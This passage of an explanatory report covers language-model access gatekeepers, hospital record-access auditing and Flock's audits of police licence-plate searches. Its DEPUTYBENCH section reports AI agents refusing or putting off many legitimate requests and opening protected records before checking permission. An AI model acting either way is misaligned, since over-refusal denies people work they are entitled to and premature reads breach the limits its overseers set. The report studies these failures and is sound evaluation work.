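Deferral also requires a model with reliable confidence scores. GPT-4o was more confident on requests where more participants agreed with its answer (a correlation of 0.51). GPT-4.1 showed no significant correlation and was nearly always confident, averaging 97%. The probabilities were not available for GPT-5. Even a reliable score reflects only the information the model has. If a requester gives a false but ordinary-sounding reason, the model may approve the request with high confidence, and the case will never reach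 a person.

### When the requester is a person

The requesters in this study were well-known apps, and the researchers assumed that none of them would try to trick the model. But a requester can influence a language model through the text it supplies. Unlike an app's standard prompt, a person's request may also have a personal motive behind it, and some people enter false reasons, as has happened with police searches of licence-plate records. The study's error rates are therefore a poor guide to how well a gatekeeper would handle a dishonest employee.

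The setting was also easier because the models had learned a great deal about Android and popular apps during training, whereas a company's internal tables and projects would be new to them. Participants were making hypothetical choices, which may have made them careless, or more attentive than they would be to a real pop-up. The models are also old now, and newer ones may do better on the sensitive requests where GPT-4o and Mistral made mistakes.

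### Tests with a written policy

Organisational permissions are easier to score when a written policy determines the answer. LLMAC, the model that Zisad and Hasan trained on the rules of an invented homework system, reached 98.5% accuracy, but on an easy test. It was right on every request for six of the seven actions, and on 92% of requests to replace a homework file. Its published scores are all consistent with a test of 200 requests in which only 29 should have been approved: 26 uploads, which anyone may make, and three replacements. A rule that approved every upload and refused everything else would get 197 of those 200 right and match LLMAC's accuracy, precision and recall. The result is weak evidence that the model learned the policy's harder conditions, such as the requirement that a homework be reviewed twice before anyone grades it.

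Real permissions also interact. An employee may be allowed to read sales data for only one region, and to export reports only after a manager signs off. OrgAccess, a 2025 benchmark built on invented organisational hierarchies, tested such combinations. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025), which extends this work to permissions on database tables and columns, reports that in OrgAccess's tests even strong models of the time, such as GPT-4.1, struggled to follow several interacting rules.

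Newer models do much better. In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) took requests from public examples written for two policy engines, programs that evaluate formal access rules, and used the engines' decisions as the correct answers. Qwen3.5-27B, a fairly small open model, was right on 99.1% of 1,215 test requests, with one false approval and ten false refusals. The false approval let a user view a folder because he owned a document inside it. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B approved 261 of the 448 requests it should have refused.

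One precaution is to require a second model to agree before anyone gets access. When Jing and colleagues added OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard as a second reviewer, it caught the single false approval but also blocked 171 legitimate requests that Qwen3.5-27B had approved. An organisation might accept that trade-off for the keys to its payment system, but probably not for routine records.

The researchers also found that a request may be blocked without the model having judged it. When they asked Qwen3.5-9B for a structured explanation with each decision, it gave no usable answer on about three-quarters of 160 requests. Each failure blocked the request, so a count of prevented misuse would have made the model look strict when it was often failing to answer.

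A separate part of their benchmark describes authorisations in ordinary language, and three security experts supplied the answers for it. At first they agreed unanimously on 186 of 200 cases and disagreed on the other 7%, even though they had all the relevant text. They still agreed far more than the phone users did, presumably because they were applying a stated policy to stated evidence rather than following their own tastes.

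If a program can already compute the right answer, replacing it with a language model only adds errors. *AI Is Not Your Policy Engine (And That's a Good Thing)*, a 2025 essay, argues that fixed rules should decide access before a language model sees any data: "If your access control lives in a prompt, it isn't access control." This is convincing for rules that someone can write down in full, but it leaves open how to handle requests that depend on whether an employee has a good reason.

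As a compromise, the model can write the rule and ordinary software can enforce it. In *Natural Language Access Control (NLAC)* (2026), models translated help-desk requests into structured policy changes, and their accuracy ranged from 24.2% to 96.9%. Several models were nearly perfect on simple requests, but only the most capable could reliably translate abstract ones. A person can inspect the proposed rule before it takes effect, which is easier than inspecting a model's judgement. However, a mistake that gets through will affect every request the rule covers.

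### Finding the facts without breaking the rules

In most workplaces, the facts that decide a request are spread across records in several systems, and some of those records are confidential. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) tests whether agents can find these facts properly. For example, when an agent is asked to pay an invoice to a new recipient, company policy requires it to confirm that the recipient has passed verification before it opens the bank details. Each of the 100 tasks has two versions with the same request, but the records permit the request in only one of them. An agent passes a task only if it completes the work in the permitted version and breaks no rule in either, so a model that always refuses scores zero.

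The two best models, GPT 6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon, each passed about 60% of the tasks but failed in opposite ways. Astra refused or put off 32% of legitimate requests, and the related model GPT 6.2 Sol did so with 45%. Neon completed 92% of the legitimate work and never carried out a prohibited payment, export or other action. But in 34% of the unauthorised cases, it opened a protected record before checking whether it was allowed to, which was itself a breach even though it then correctly refused the request.

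Across all 11 model configurations, 78% of the violations in unauthorised cases were premature reads, and only 9% were wrong decisions by an agent that had already gathered enough evidence. Excessive caution also often came from an incomplete search. In 58% of Astra's failures on legitimate requests, it never looked at the record that would have settled the matter. *SudoBench* (2026) found a similar imbalance. Models given context about what was authorised refused about 91% of unauthorised requests on average but completed only 54% to 58% of authorised ones, though some of those failures came from turn limits.

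Zhao and Lin selected their 100 tasks partly because models found them hard, so the scores probably understate how well agents handle ordinary requests. On a separate set of 24 tasks, which they fixed before testing any model, Astra passed 93% and Neon 79%. Both reached 100% when given a short checklist that named the policy and the conditions to confirm, without revealing whether the conditions held. An organisation could write such a checklist for payments to new recipients, but it would be much harder to write one for an analyst's request to use an unfamiliar table in a project nobody has done before.

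## Auditing who opens patient records in hospitals

The language models in these experiments judged requests before anyone saw the data. Hospitals instead usually give clinical staff broad access to patients' records, log every access, and look for misuse afterwards. The systems described here use fixed rules, database queries and mathematical optimisation, so they are simpler than language-model agents. But they produce far more suspicious cases than people can check, a problem that any AI auditor will share.

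### Why hospitals let staff in first

A doctor who cannot open the record of an unconscious patient may give a drug the patient is allergic to. Røstad's doctoral thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), argues that in a crisis the availability of information takes precedence over privacy, so clinicians need a way past the access rules. Hystad's Norwegian master's thesis on access to patient records, *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal* (2014), says that health care follows the rule "when in doubt, allow", whereas most other safety-critical systems follow "when in doubt, deny". The health care rule reverses the default that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended.

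Good rules are also hard to write for a hospital. Patients move between wards, diagnoses change, and specialists advise on patients they never meet. *Explanation-Based Auditing* (Fabbri and LeFevre, 2011) notes that residents and medical students may change departments as often as once a week. A rule based on department would soon be out of date.

Hospitals can be both too strict and too lax about access to patient records. Hystad cites a survey of 395 Norwegian doctors, medical secretaries and radiographers, in which 26.5% said that a lack of access had kept them from doing part of their work, and 17.6% admitted having read a patient's record at least once without a professional reason. The second figure is probably too low, since people tend to under-report their own misconduct.

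Sweden's privacy regulator, IMY, says that care providers must analyse needs and risks before they assign permissions, even if they also train staff and check logs. Norway has tried to tie access to decisions about care. If a surgeon records that a patient should return for a check-up in a year, the doctor who performs the check-up gets access to the record. Hystad surveyed users and administrators of this scheme and found that staff still had to override it extensively. The overrides produced long logs that nobody followed up systematically.

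### Break-glass access

This kind of override is called break-glass access, after the glass over a fire alarm. The employee sees a warning, usually has to give a reason, and can then open the record. Some systems also require the password again, show only part of the record, or end the access after a set time. The hospital doesn't refuse anyone who insists, so protecting records depends on employees' reluctance to use the override without cause and on someone checking afterwards.

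In *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, Røstad and Edsberg (2006) examined the access logs of a hospital record system. Staff overrode the access rules so often and so widely that the researchers no longer considered the overrides exceptions. The log was also too large to audit for misuse, and many of the reasons staff recorded were predefined or uninformative. The few informative reasons did show which ordinary needs the access rules had failed to cover.

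According to Hystad, Røstad later counted 54,096 uses of a milder override, meant for legitimate needs outside emergencies, in one month at eight hospitals in central Norway. That is about 225 per hospital per day. At Rikshospitalet, a large hospital in Oslo, staff used such an override for about 15% of the documents they opened. A third of the heaviest users did not consciously choose among the listed reasons.

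A hospital in Porto tried break-glass on a narrower set of records. Portuguese law restricts genetic information to a defined group of professionals, so from May 2009 the hospital showed everyone else a warning when they tried to open a genetic report. Ferreira, Farinha and colleagues, in *Log Analysis of Human Computer Interactions Regarding Break The Glass Accesses* (2013), counted 5,608 attempts by people outside the group up to the end of 2012. They went ahead in 55% of cases and gave up in 45%, mostly by closing the browser window instead of pressing the button for declining. The 45% can't all be counted as prevented snooping, because the log doesn't show how many of these attempts were by clinicians who needed the report and were frightened off or confused.

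The authorised group made only 9% of all attempts after the warnings began, so probably either the list of authorised people was wrong or the law suited the work badly. The reasons people gave didn't show which. Among the three people who broke the glass most often, one chose "I belong or should belong to the authorised group" all 131 times, and another chose urgency 134 times out of 137. Both may have had good reasons each time, but an auditor could not tell from answers that hardly varied.

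### Looking for the reason in other records

Fabbri and LeFevre proposed to find the reason without asking the employee. Hospital databases record appointments, prescriptions, test requests and much else, and most legitimate accesses should leave some trace there. Their system handles each entry in the log as follows:

1. It reads which employee opened which patient's record, and when. Suppose Dr Dave opened Alice's.
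2. Starting from Alice, it searches other tables for a chain of links that leads back to Dave. An appointment between the two completes the chain. An appointment between Alice and some other doctor does not, unless a further record connects that doctor to Dave.
3. If it finds a chain, it turns the chain into a sentence, such as "Alice had an appointment with Dr Dave on 1 January". Alice could read this herself in an online list of everyone who had opened her record.
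4. If it finds no chain, the access remains unexplained, and the hospital's compliance office can concentrate on such cases.

An administrator could write the general patterns, called explanation templates, by hand. But nobody knows every reason why a large hospital's staff open records, so the software also proposes templates. It builds chains outward from the patient one link at a time and drops any chain that covers less than 1% of accesses, since adding links can only reduce coverage. It keeps the chains that reach the employee. Six days of data yielded 277 templates, few enough for an administrator to review them all and reject any that don't describe a proper reason for opening a record.

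Many honest accesses still lacked a chain. Appointments usually name the doctor and omit the nurse who works alongside. To fill this gap, Fabbri and LeFevre inferred who works together from the records that people open. The strength of the link between two employees is

link = sum of 1/n², over all patients whose records both employees opened,

where n is the number of staff who opened that patient's record. Two people who were the only ones to open a record gain 1/4 from it, while two out of twenty gain just 1/400. A clustering program then sorts the staff into groups with strong internal links. One of the groups it found clearly matched the cancer centre. Another matched psychiatric care and included the medical students who were on rotation there that week. The nurse's access now has an explanation: Alice had an appointment with Dave, and the nurse is in Dave's group.

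### What "94% explained" leaves out

Fabbri and LeFevre tested the method on a week of logs from the University of Michigan Health System, with about 4.5 million accesses by 12,000 employees to the records of 124,000 patients. They could explain over 94% of accesses. If that rate held all week, just under 270,000 accesses would remain unexplained, still far too many for a compliance office to review.

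Repeat accesses also account for much of the 94%. If an employee had opened the same patient's record before, the system treated the earlier access as an explanation for the later one. This is reasonable for a nurse who checks a chart ten times in a shift, but it also means that if a snooper's first access goes undetected, the system will treat every later access to that record as explained.

First accesses are therefore the harder test. Appointments, visits and documents that named the employee explained only about 11% of them. Fabbri and LeFevre then added laboratory, medication and radiology records and the inferred groups. Longer chains explained more of the first accesses on the final day:

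| Chain from patient to employee | First accesses explained |
|---|---|
| One direct link, such as an appointment | 34% |
| Two kinds of event, such as an appointment and a prescription | 51% |
| A link through someone in the same working group | 73% |

Audits are most likely to wrongly flag honest people whose work leaves few records. The departments with the most unexplained accesses included anaesthesiology, the paging service, and a team of nurses who help with intravenous lines throughout the hospital. Nobody recorded why each of these nurses had treated a particular patient, so every new patient made them look suspicious. Adding the missing records helps more than investigating the nurses. The laboratory and radiology tables were added to the study for this reason, after the first results left many accesses by consulting departments unexplained.

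False negatives can occur when a snooping employee has a real link to the patient. If a doctor sees Alice about a broken wrist, that appointment also explains the doctor opening her psychiatric notes. The working groups extend this problem to many more people. If Alice is a patient at the cancer centre, almost anyone in its group could look her up out of curiosity and have an explanation. Employees might also create their own link, for instance by adding a document to her file.

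The researchers tested for wrong explanations by mixing the real log with an equally large fake one that paired employees and patients at random. With the broadest useful groups and the original tables, about 93% of the accesses that the system explained were real. When they added the laboratory, medication and radiology data, the figure fell to 66%. The study calls this figure precision, but it did not measure what share of an auditor's flags would be correct.

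Random fakes are also easier to detect than real snooping. A randomly chosen employee and patient are almost never connected, but snoopers look up colleagues, relatives and neighbours. A colleague who is also a patient of the department has many recorded links to the people most likely to snoop. So the method would probably miss more real snooping than the experiment suggests.

### How much checking is enough to deter

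An auditor who can inspect only a few accesses may still prevent many improper ones, if staff know that inspections happen and fear the consequences. *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) models this as a game between a hospital and an employee tempted to snoop. The hospital first chooses how likely it is to inspect each kind of access and how severely to punish violations. The employee learns this policy and then picks the most rewarding violation, or none. The policy has to work even when everyone knows it, so the hospital gains nothing by keeping its methods secret.

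The simplest case involves one kind of access. Suppose a snooper gains g if nobody inspects the access and loses f if somebody does, with f already including the punishment. If the hospital inspects with probability p, the snooper can expect

(1 − p)·g − p·f.

Snooping stops being worthwhile when this is zero or less, which rearranges to

p ≥ g ÷ (g + f).

If g is 1 and f is 19, the hospital needs to inspect only 1 in 20 such accesses. A severe penalty therefore appears to make up for a small audit team. Blocki and colleagues add that fear of heavy fines can damage the working environment and reduce productivity, so their model optimizes the combination of inspections and penalties instead of setting the penalty as high as possible.

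The 5% depends on numbers that a hospital rarely knows. Someone who wants to sell a celebrity's diagnosis, or find a partner who has fled, has much more to gain than a person who is mildly curious. The penalty also deters only as far as staff expect managers to apply it. Finally, the inspector has to recognise misuse, which is difficult when the snooper has an appointment to point to. The required inspection rate changes sharply with each assumption:

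| Situation | Inspection rate needed |
|---|---|
| Gain of 1, loss of 19 | 5% |
| Gain of 19, loss of 19 | 50% |
| Gain of 1, but managers apply the loss of 19 in only one case in ten | 34% |
| Gain of 1, loss of 19, but inspectors recognise only half of the misuse | 10% |

If inspectors recognised less than 5% of misuse, even inspecting every access would not deter the curious employee in the first row. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026), a more recent mathematical study of people who adapt to audits, lists noisy or partial verification as an open problem.

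Inspecting even 5% of cases is demanding at a hospital's scale. Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee logged around 1.8 million accesses on a workday in 2017, so a 5% rate would mean 90,000 inspections a day. Its software raised more than 30,000 alerts a day, 5% of which is about 1,500. Auditors can only hope to reach the required rate by concentrating on alerts. But then someone who snoops without triggering an alert faces no risk of inspection, so no penalty will deter them.

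Some people will snoop however likely they are to be caught, because they act on impulse, don't know the policy or believe that nobody will notice. Hystad reports that Norway's health inspectorate named the low risk of detection and punishment among the causes of poor access control. A hospital that wants to use the formula would first have to make inspections visible to its staff.

### Choosing which alerts to check

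Yan, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Get Your Workload in Order*, applied audit games to Vanderbilt's alerts. Each of four rules raised an alert when the employee and patient shared a surname, shared an address, worked in the same department, or lived within half a mile of each other. Some accesses triggered several rules, and the researchers treated the common combinations as separate types, for a total of seven. After they removed repeat accesses, there were about 420 alerts on an average day.

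If auditors always start with the most serious type of alert and work down the list until the day's time runs out, a snooper who knows the order can exploit it. For example, if they always check alerts about relatives first and never reach those about neighbours, an employee can open a neighbour's record without being caught. The study's method instead changes the order at random from day to day, with carefully chosen odds, and caps the time spent on each type so that one common alert can't use up all the day's time.

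In a simulation based on 28 workdays of logs, the fixed order performed very poorly, and the randomised policy beat it and two other baselines. With a budget of 90 inspections a day, less than a quarter of the average daily number of alerts, none of the simulated snoopers found it worthwhile to open a record.

Yan and colleagues chose the gains and penalties for snooping themselves, calling them ad hoc, and assumed that would-be snoopers know the policy and respond perfectly to it. They did not observe whether real employees snooped less. Because the gains depended on the type of alert, the model leaves out a snooper who badly wants to see a record that triggers no alert, such as that of a former partner who now lives across town.

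The alert rules also produce more false positives for some employees than for others. In another set of Vanderbilt logs from 2017, a shared surname alone accounted for about 197 of roughly 460 alerts a day. An employee called Smith will set off that rule far more often than a colleague with a rare name. Staff who live near the hospital and treat their neighbours will also set off far more alerts. Deterrence theory does not protect these employees, because its model covers only the guilty and includes no harm to innocent people who are inspected.

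### Warning people before they look

A break-glass warning normally appears whenever an access triggers a rule, regardless of how likely anyone is to check that access later. Yan, Xu and colleagues studied whether a hospital could do better by choosing when to warn, in *To Warn or Not to Warn* (2019, presented at a database conference in 2020). In their design, software decides as each alert arrives whether to show a message such as "Your access may be investigated. Would you like to proceed?" Auditors inspect some of the accesses at the end of the day.

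In the earlier example, deterring a snooper with a gain of 1 and a loss of 19 requires an inspection rate of 5%. If the hospital has capacity for only 3% and gives no warnings, snooping is worthwhile on average, and 97% of it escapes inspection. Suppose instead that the software warns on a random 60% of alerts, and the hospital reserves all its inspections for people who go ahead after a warning. Their risk of inspection is 3% ÷ 60%, or 5%, so a calculating snooper who sees the warning gives up. The other 40% see no warning and get away with it. The same number of planned inspections therefore cuts successful snooping from 97% of attempts to 40%.

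When auditors inspect only warned accesses, as in this example, a snooper could keep trying until no warning appears and then proceed safely. Yan and colleagues respond that each abandoned attempt identifies the person, and they set aside 1% or 5% of the budget to investigate repeated attempts. That defence works only if abandoned attempts are rare or clearly suspicious, and at Vanderbilt they were neither. Over three months of alert logs, users who received a warning gave up 18.6% of the time. Because real attacks are very rare, the researchers treated practically all the users who gave up as ordinary staff abandoning legitimate work.

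For the main test, they used 56 workdays of Vanderbilt logs containing 10.75 million distinct combinations of day, employee and patient, and over 26,000 alerts. They compared the warning policy with one that also updated its inspection plan during the day but sent no warnings. The improvement in the auditor's expected payoff depended on the budget and on the assumed harm when an honest employee gives up:

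| Inspections per day | Improvement, low cost of scaring off staff | Improvement, high cost |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 16% | 3% |
| 50 | 47% | 31% |
| 70 | 77% | 62% |

In the high-cost column, the larger share of the budget is also reserved for repeated attempts. Warnings therefore helped most when the hospital already had a good number of inspections to back them up. They barely helped when there were few inspections and the cost of interruptions was higher.

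These percentages describe a score built from an expert's estimates of gains and losses, so the 77% figure does not mean that snooping fell by 77%. Even the "high" value for the harm from one honest employee giving up seems low for a hospital, at 10 points against 400 to 2,000 for a missed violation. If a nurse abandons a record that contains a warning about a dangerous drug, the harm could exceed that of most snooping. A hospital could reduce this risk by exempting emergency departments from warnings, or by training staff to continue when they have a reason. Training is cheap, and the study's calculations show that the auditor's score improves as fewer honest users quit.

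### Anomaly detectors and shared records

Anomaly detectors can look for suspicious access without a recorded reason for it. *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection* (2026), a study of health records exchanged between providers, describes a 2014 detector that adapted a technique online shops use to predict what a customer will buy from the purchases of similar customers. The detector predicted which patients' records an employee would open from those that similar employees had opened, and treated large departures from the prediction as suspicious. The 2026 study notes that the detector relied on past data from a single site and ignored context such as the time of day and the employee's organisation.

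Sharing records between hospitals makes both approaches harder. When a doctor at one hospital opens a record held by another, the appointment that explains it may exist only in the database of the doctor's own hospital. The other hospital's auditor would find no chain and might report an honest doctor. An anomaly detector trained at either hospital could make the same mistake, because its training data would include few such cases.

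A language-model auditor might recover some of the missing links by reading referral letters, staff rotas and handover notes. For example, it could find that a ward had asked the intravenous-line team for help, and clear the nurse who came of opening the record improperly. But like Meta's agents, it would rely partly on text written by the people it was checking.

A hospital would have to test such an auditor on confirmed snooping and on unusual but legitimate work to know whether it improves on the older methods. Fabbri and LeFevre used random fake accesses, and both studies by Yan and colleagues used simulated snoopers, so none of the three provides a detection rate for real misuse to compare with the auditor's.

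## Flock's automated audit of police license-plate searches

US police departments have uncovered many real snoopers, whereas the hospital studies tested their methods on invented ones. Flock Safety, an Atlanta company, runs more than 120,000 roadside cameras that photograph passing cars. Image-recognition software reads the license plates, and police can search the resulting database to find out where a car has been. Since April 2026, Flock has also offered software that audits those searches and flags officers who may be misusing the system.

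### The database and the stalking cases

An officer types a plate number into Flock and sees when and where cameras recorded the car. Flock does not require a warrant. The ACLU, a US civil liberties group, says that 75% of Flock's police customers share their data nationally, so one search can cover cameras across the country. An officer can also put a car on a "hot list" and get an alert whenever a camera records it. Flock has about 140,000 active users.

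A Washington Post investigation, republished in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (2026), found that authorities had accused or charged at least 50 officers over unauthorised use of plate readers. Flock's system was involved in 46 of the cases. In 26 of the 50, investigators or prosecutors said the officer had spied on a wife, a girlfriend, a former partner, a former partner's new partner or a woman he wanted to meet.

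Some of these officers searched for the same people repeatedly. A former Milwaukee officer looked up a romantic partner's location 124 times, according to court documents described in WKBW's *Flock rolls out new police auditing and accountability controls following surveillance concerns*. Public logs show that the police chief of Braselton, Georgia, ran about 600 searches for a former girlfriend and her teenage daughter, many of them between midnight and 4 a.m. He texted the woman about where she had been, and she paid a mechanic to look for a tracker on her car. State agents arrested him in November 2025 on charges including stalking, and he died before trial.

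### What Audit Assistance does

Flock permanently logs who searched for what, when, and for what stated reason. Until 2026, someone in each police department had to read the log to find misuse, and experts told the Post that many departments probably never did.

Flock's Audit Assistance, launched in April 2026, automatically reviews police license-plate searches. The software looks for search patterns outside an agency's normal usage, a company spokesperson said in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *More Georgia officers arrested for Flock camera misuse, officials say* (2026). It flags, for example, repeated searches for the same vehicle and searches by off-duty officers, according to The Post. The software then notifies a police supervisor in the app, and the supervisor looks into the case.

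These descriptions fit an anomaly detector, perhaps combined with a few fixed rules. Nothing in them suggests a language-model agent that opens case files or asks the officer for an explanation. They also give no thresholds, so an outsider cannot tell how many searches for one car would trigger an alert, though the Milwaukee officer's 124 searches presumably would have.

The feature was voluntary at first. About a quarter of agencies had turned it on by the beginning of August, and around a third by the middle of the month. On 13 August, after the Post published its findings, Flock announced that every police customer must use it by the end of 2026. Flock also began suspending users after unusual searches until an administrator reviews the case.

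Under the same changes, officers must enter a case number with every search. They can skip it in an emergency, but the system will flag those searches for review. Flock also cut the standard period for keeping camera data from 30 days to seven, although agencies may still choose a longer one. The shorter period could make stalking easier to detect. To reconstruct a former partner's movements over a year, an officer could previously search about once a month, but would now have to search every week, which would leave about 52 entries in the log instead of 12.

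### Dismissals and arrests in Georgia

Georgia is one of at least eight states where misusing plate-reader data is a crime. Its police departments have announced dozens of suspensions, dismissals and arrests since the tool appeared, though not all of them credit the tool. The table lists cases described by Croft (2026), in *Tool for tracking Flock camera access leads to more police abuse allegations*, and by the Georgia Bureau of Investigation.

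| Agency | Consequence | How officials say the misuse came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Savannah police | Six employees dismissed, at least four people charged | Flock's audit software, then an internal investigation |
| Albany police | Five officers dismissed and charged | An internal audit; Flock credits Audit Assistance |
| DeKalb County police | Eight employees suspended | An audit, with no tool named |
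| Conyers police | A dispatch supervisor charged | An audit, with no tool named |
| Richmond County sheriff | Three deputies dismissed and charged | An investigation |
| Polk County police | A former officer charged | A state investigation that the department requested |

Savannah is the software's clearest success. The city's mayor said the software identified potential misuse, which led to an internal investigation and then the dismissals. The Georgia Bureau of Investigation (2026) describes the start of the case less specifically, as "an internal audit of the Flock Safety System".

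It is less certain that Audit Assistance found the misuse in Albany. Flock (2026) credits the tool in the headline of a press release, but in the text it credits its "audit records", which could mean the ordinary log. The Georgia Bureau of Investigation (2026) again mentions only an internal audit in its July release. The log existed for years before the new software. If a supervisor found the five officers by reading the log, the case supports paying attention to logs but provides little evidence about automated detection.

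The surge in arrests probably also includes a backlog of older misuse. State investigators say that the former Polk County officer misused the system in 2024 and 2025. A department that audits its old logs for the first time can uncover several years of misuse at once, so the number of officers caught in the first few months is a poor guide to how many the tool will catch each year.

Investigators accuse a former employee of the Effingham County sheriff's office of using its Flock system more than 60 times in three weeks after he had left for another job. The office could have prevented at least this alleged offence with a much simpler safeguard than an automated audit, by closing his account on his last day.

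### The Atlanta audit

Atlanta's police force, the largest in Georgia, had announced no misuse of its own when the other cases emerged. In August 2026 the mayor ordered the police and the city's law department to review the system. State law makes misuse a crime but does not require departments to audit searches. *Amid growing scrutiny, Atlanta police look to root out Flock camera misuse* (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026) reports that the police assembled an internal team to look for unauthorised searches.

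The team examined all 115,578 searches that officers had made so far in 2026 and flagged about 79 (0.07%). The city stressed that a flag did not necessarily mean a violation (Abusaid, 2026, *Flock audit finds dozens of questionable searches by Atlanta police officers*). The police chief expected the investigation of the flagged searches to take up to 60 days.

The department has not said publicly how the team chose the 79 or whether it used Audit Assistance, and it declined to describe the process to WSB-TV during the audit. The team probably used some kind of software, because the audit lasted about a month and checking every entry by hand would have meant reading nearly 4,000 a day.

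The outcome was still undecided on 18 November. WSB Radio's *Atlanta police audit finds majority of Flock searches complied with policy* (2026) reports that 79 searches were under investigation, with a result again expected within the next 60 days. It also reports the audit's finding that 99.93% of searches were within policy and training. That figure is the share of searches the team did not flag. Confirming that a search complied with policy would require checking its purpose against a case, and the department has not said that anyone did this for the other 115,499 searches.

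The percentage is also based on searches, although the public is mainly concerned about officers. The 79 searches could have been made by 79 people who each looked up a neighbour once, or by one person following a former partner. The Braselton chief's 600 searches would have made up only about 0.5% of a log the size of Atlanta's.

While the investigation continued, the department began auditing searches every month, updated its training, defined prohibited uses more clearly and restricted access by outside agencies. The monthly audits are the most useful of these changes if the department publishes the results.

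### Innocent officers and lockouts

The best evidence on false positives comes from McDonough, a small city south of Atlanta. From January to July 2026, Flock's auditing system flagged 32 searches by the city's police officers. The police department reviewed them and found that all complied with its policy, WSB-TV (2026) reports. If the department was right, every flag was a false positive.

However, the department was judging its own staff, and according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *No misuse of Flock cameras in McDonough, audit reveals*, it did not explain why the software had flagged the searches. Without that explanation, an outsider cannot tell whether the software was too sensitive or the reviewers were too lenient.

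If the lockout had been active in McDonough's small department, those flags could have locked innocent officers out about once a week. None of the published Georgia cases involves a wrongful lockout, but the feature is new and agencies had until the end of the year to adopt it. Officers who lose access for an afternoon may also have no reason to tell a reporter.

The harm from a lockout would depend on how quickly someone reviews the case. In July 2026, plate readers helped Atlanta police find a stolen car with a toddler inside, and a lockout at such a moment could be dangerous. A colleague can usually run the search instead, since every officer in Atlanta has access. That limits the danger, but it also gives an officer who was using the system to stalk someone an easy way around the lockout. Reports of Flock's announcement mention no deadline for the review. A short-staffed department will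 want its officers back quickly, which may encourage administrators to clear alerts without much thought.

The president of Atlanta's police union and a lawyer who defends officers both told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that the audit could flag someone over a typing error. The required case number is another entry that officers could mistype.

Even a search that looks personal can be legitimate. In November 2026 a police sergeant near Atlanta returned to work after investigators determined that he had not misused Flock. WSB-TV's *Metro Atlanta cop didn’t misuse Flock cameras* (2026) reports that his partner's former partner had accused him after an arrest for drink-driving. Software that knew about the relationship might well have raised the same suspicion, but a human had to establish what the sergeant had actually done.

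### False reasons

Flock's search form has long had a box where officers enter their reason for a search, and officers have typed whatever they liked. Chad Marlow, a lawyer at the ACLU, describes how this defeated an earlier safeguard, a filter Flock introduced in June 2025 to block searches for impermissible purposes, such as those related to abortion in states that prohibit sharing such data. Officers soon found that the system would accept "investigation" or even "hehehe". Flock then replaced the box with a drop-down menu, which, as Marlow points out, gave officers a list of acceptable reasons to choose from, whether or not they were true.

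The menu may have made an auditor's work harder. If an officer types "hehehe" as the reason for a search, a reviewer can see that the officer did not take the question seriously and ask why, but a false choice from a menu looks the same as a true one. According to the criminal complaint, a Wisconsin officer accused of using Flock to check whether his girlfriend had visited an abortion clinic labelled his searches as "welfare" checks. He has pleaded not guilty.

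*The High Crime of “LMAO”* (Alajaji and Maass, 2026), a report by the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), documents nonsense reasons that police entered for their searches. In May 2025, an officer in Goshen searched data from 82,413 cameras and gave the reason as "idk" ("I don't know"). Other entries that the EFF found, listed by 404 Media, include "blah", "WEIRD KID" and "asdfg". In the log for the Spokane County network in Washington, RANGE Media found 15 searches with some variation of "bad guy" as the reason.

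Many of these officers were probably lazy rather than corrupt. In Joplin, Missouri, a group opposed to the cameras obtained the police logs and found a one-word reason for 85% of searches, such as "drugs" or "suspicious", while fewer than 3% were linked to a criminal case. A police intelligence centre near Houston advised officers to be "as vague as permissible" so that public records requests would not reveal sensitive information, according to 404 Media's *Police Told to Be ‘as Vague as Permissible’*. Protecting a live investigation is reasonable, but the advice makes honest entries look like evasive ones. An anomaly detector trained on logs like Joplin's would treat a one-word reason as normal.

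In September 2026 the reporting turned to case numbers. *'I don't remember the case number leave me alone'* (Collins, 2026) takes its title from an officer's entry. This entry does not fully establish that officers invent case numbers, because 404 Media lists "leave me alone" among entries in the reason box. The case number was also optional at most agencies until Flock's August changes. It will not be clear until 2027 how officers behave once the form requires a case number for every search.

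### Why an unchecked case number adds little

Suppose an officer investigating a stolen van wants to follow his former wife. He enters her plate and the van's case number. Software could confirm that the number is correctly formatted and belongs to an open case assigned to him, without detecting a problem. Only comparing the plate with the case file would show that her car has nothing to do with the van.

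A form that accepts any case number therefore mainly stops people who don't make the effort to find one. The Record's *Flock tightens privacy controls amid scandals over officer abuse* notes that the announcement did not make clear what would prevent an officer from lying about the reason for a search. Flock also plans an "evidence mode" that keeps data beyond the usual seven days when a search is tied to a case number. Marlow notes that it is unclear how much data this will keep. If it covers everything a search returns, the officer's false case number would also keep the record of his former wife's movements for longer.

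Requiring a case number still has some value once a search is under suspicion. An investigator can check a specific number, whereas "investigation" is too vague to disprove. Jay Stanley, an ACLU policy analyst, told the Post that requiring a number could help deter and expose false entries if the department is well run and wants to find them. McDonough now demands a case number for each search and plans weekly reviews. If the reviewers open the case files behind even a few randomly chosen searches, officers will have a reason to enter true numbers.

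Automatic checking would look for a link between the plate and the case, through a witness statement, a vehicle description or a suspect's registration, much as the hospital software looks for a chain of records between an employee and a patient. Many honest searches would have no link at first, because an officer may search for a plate minutes after hearing it over the radio and write the report that evening. The software could wait a few days before comparing the search with the report. Even then, the officer who made the search may also write the report and could add the plate to it.

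### What share of misuse the tool catches

Flock argues that the rise in offenders caught shows that its safeguards work. In its August announcement, as Marlow quotes it, the company said that identification of misuse went up after it introduced the audit tool. Marlow replies that nobody knows how many officers misuse the system, so the tool could be catching 95% of them or 5%. If it had exposed 50 officers, there would be about 53 offenders at a 95% detection rate and 1,000 at 5%.

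Marlow's argument is stronger. The increase in detections is good news and is evidence that the tool has some use, but detections would also rise if misuse were growing or if newspaper reports had made supervisors check more carefully. Marlow asks for an independent evaluation. Evaluators could plant known improper searches in the log and measure what share of them the tool misses.

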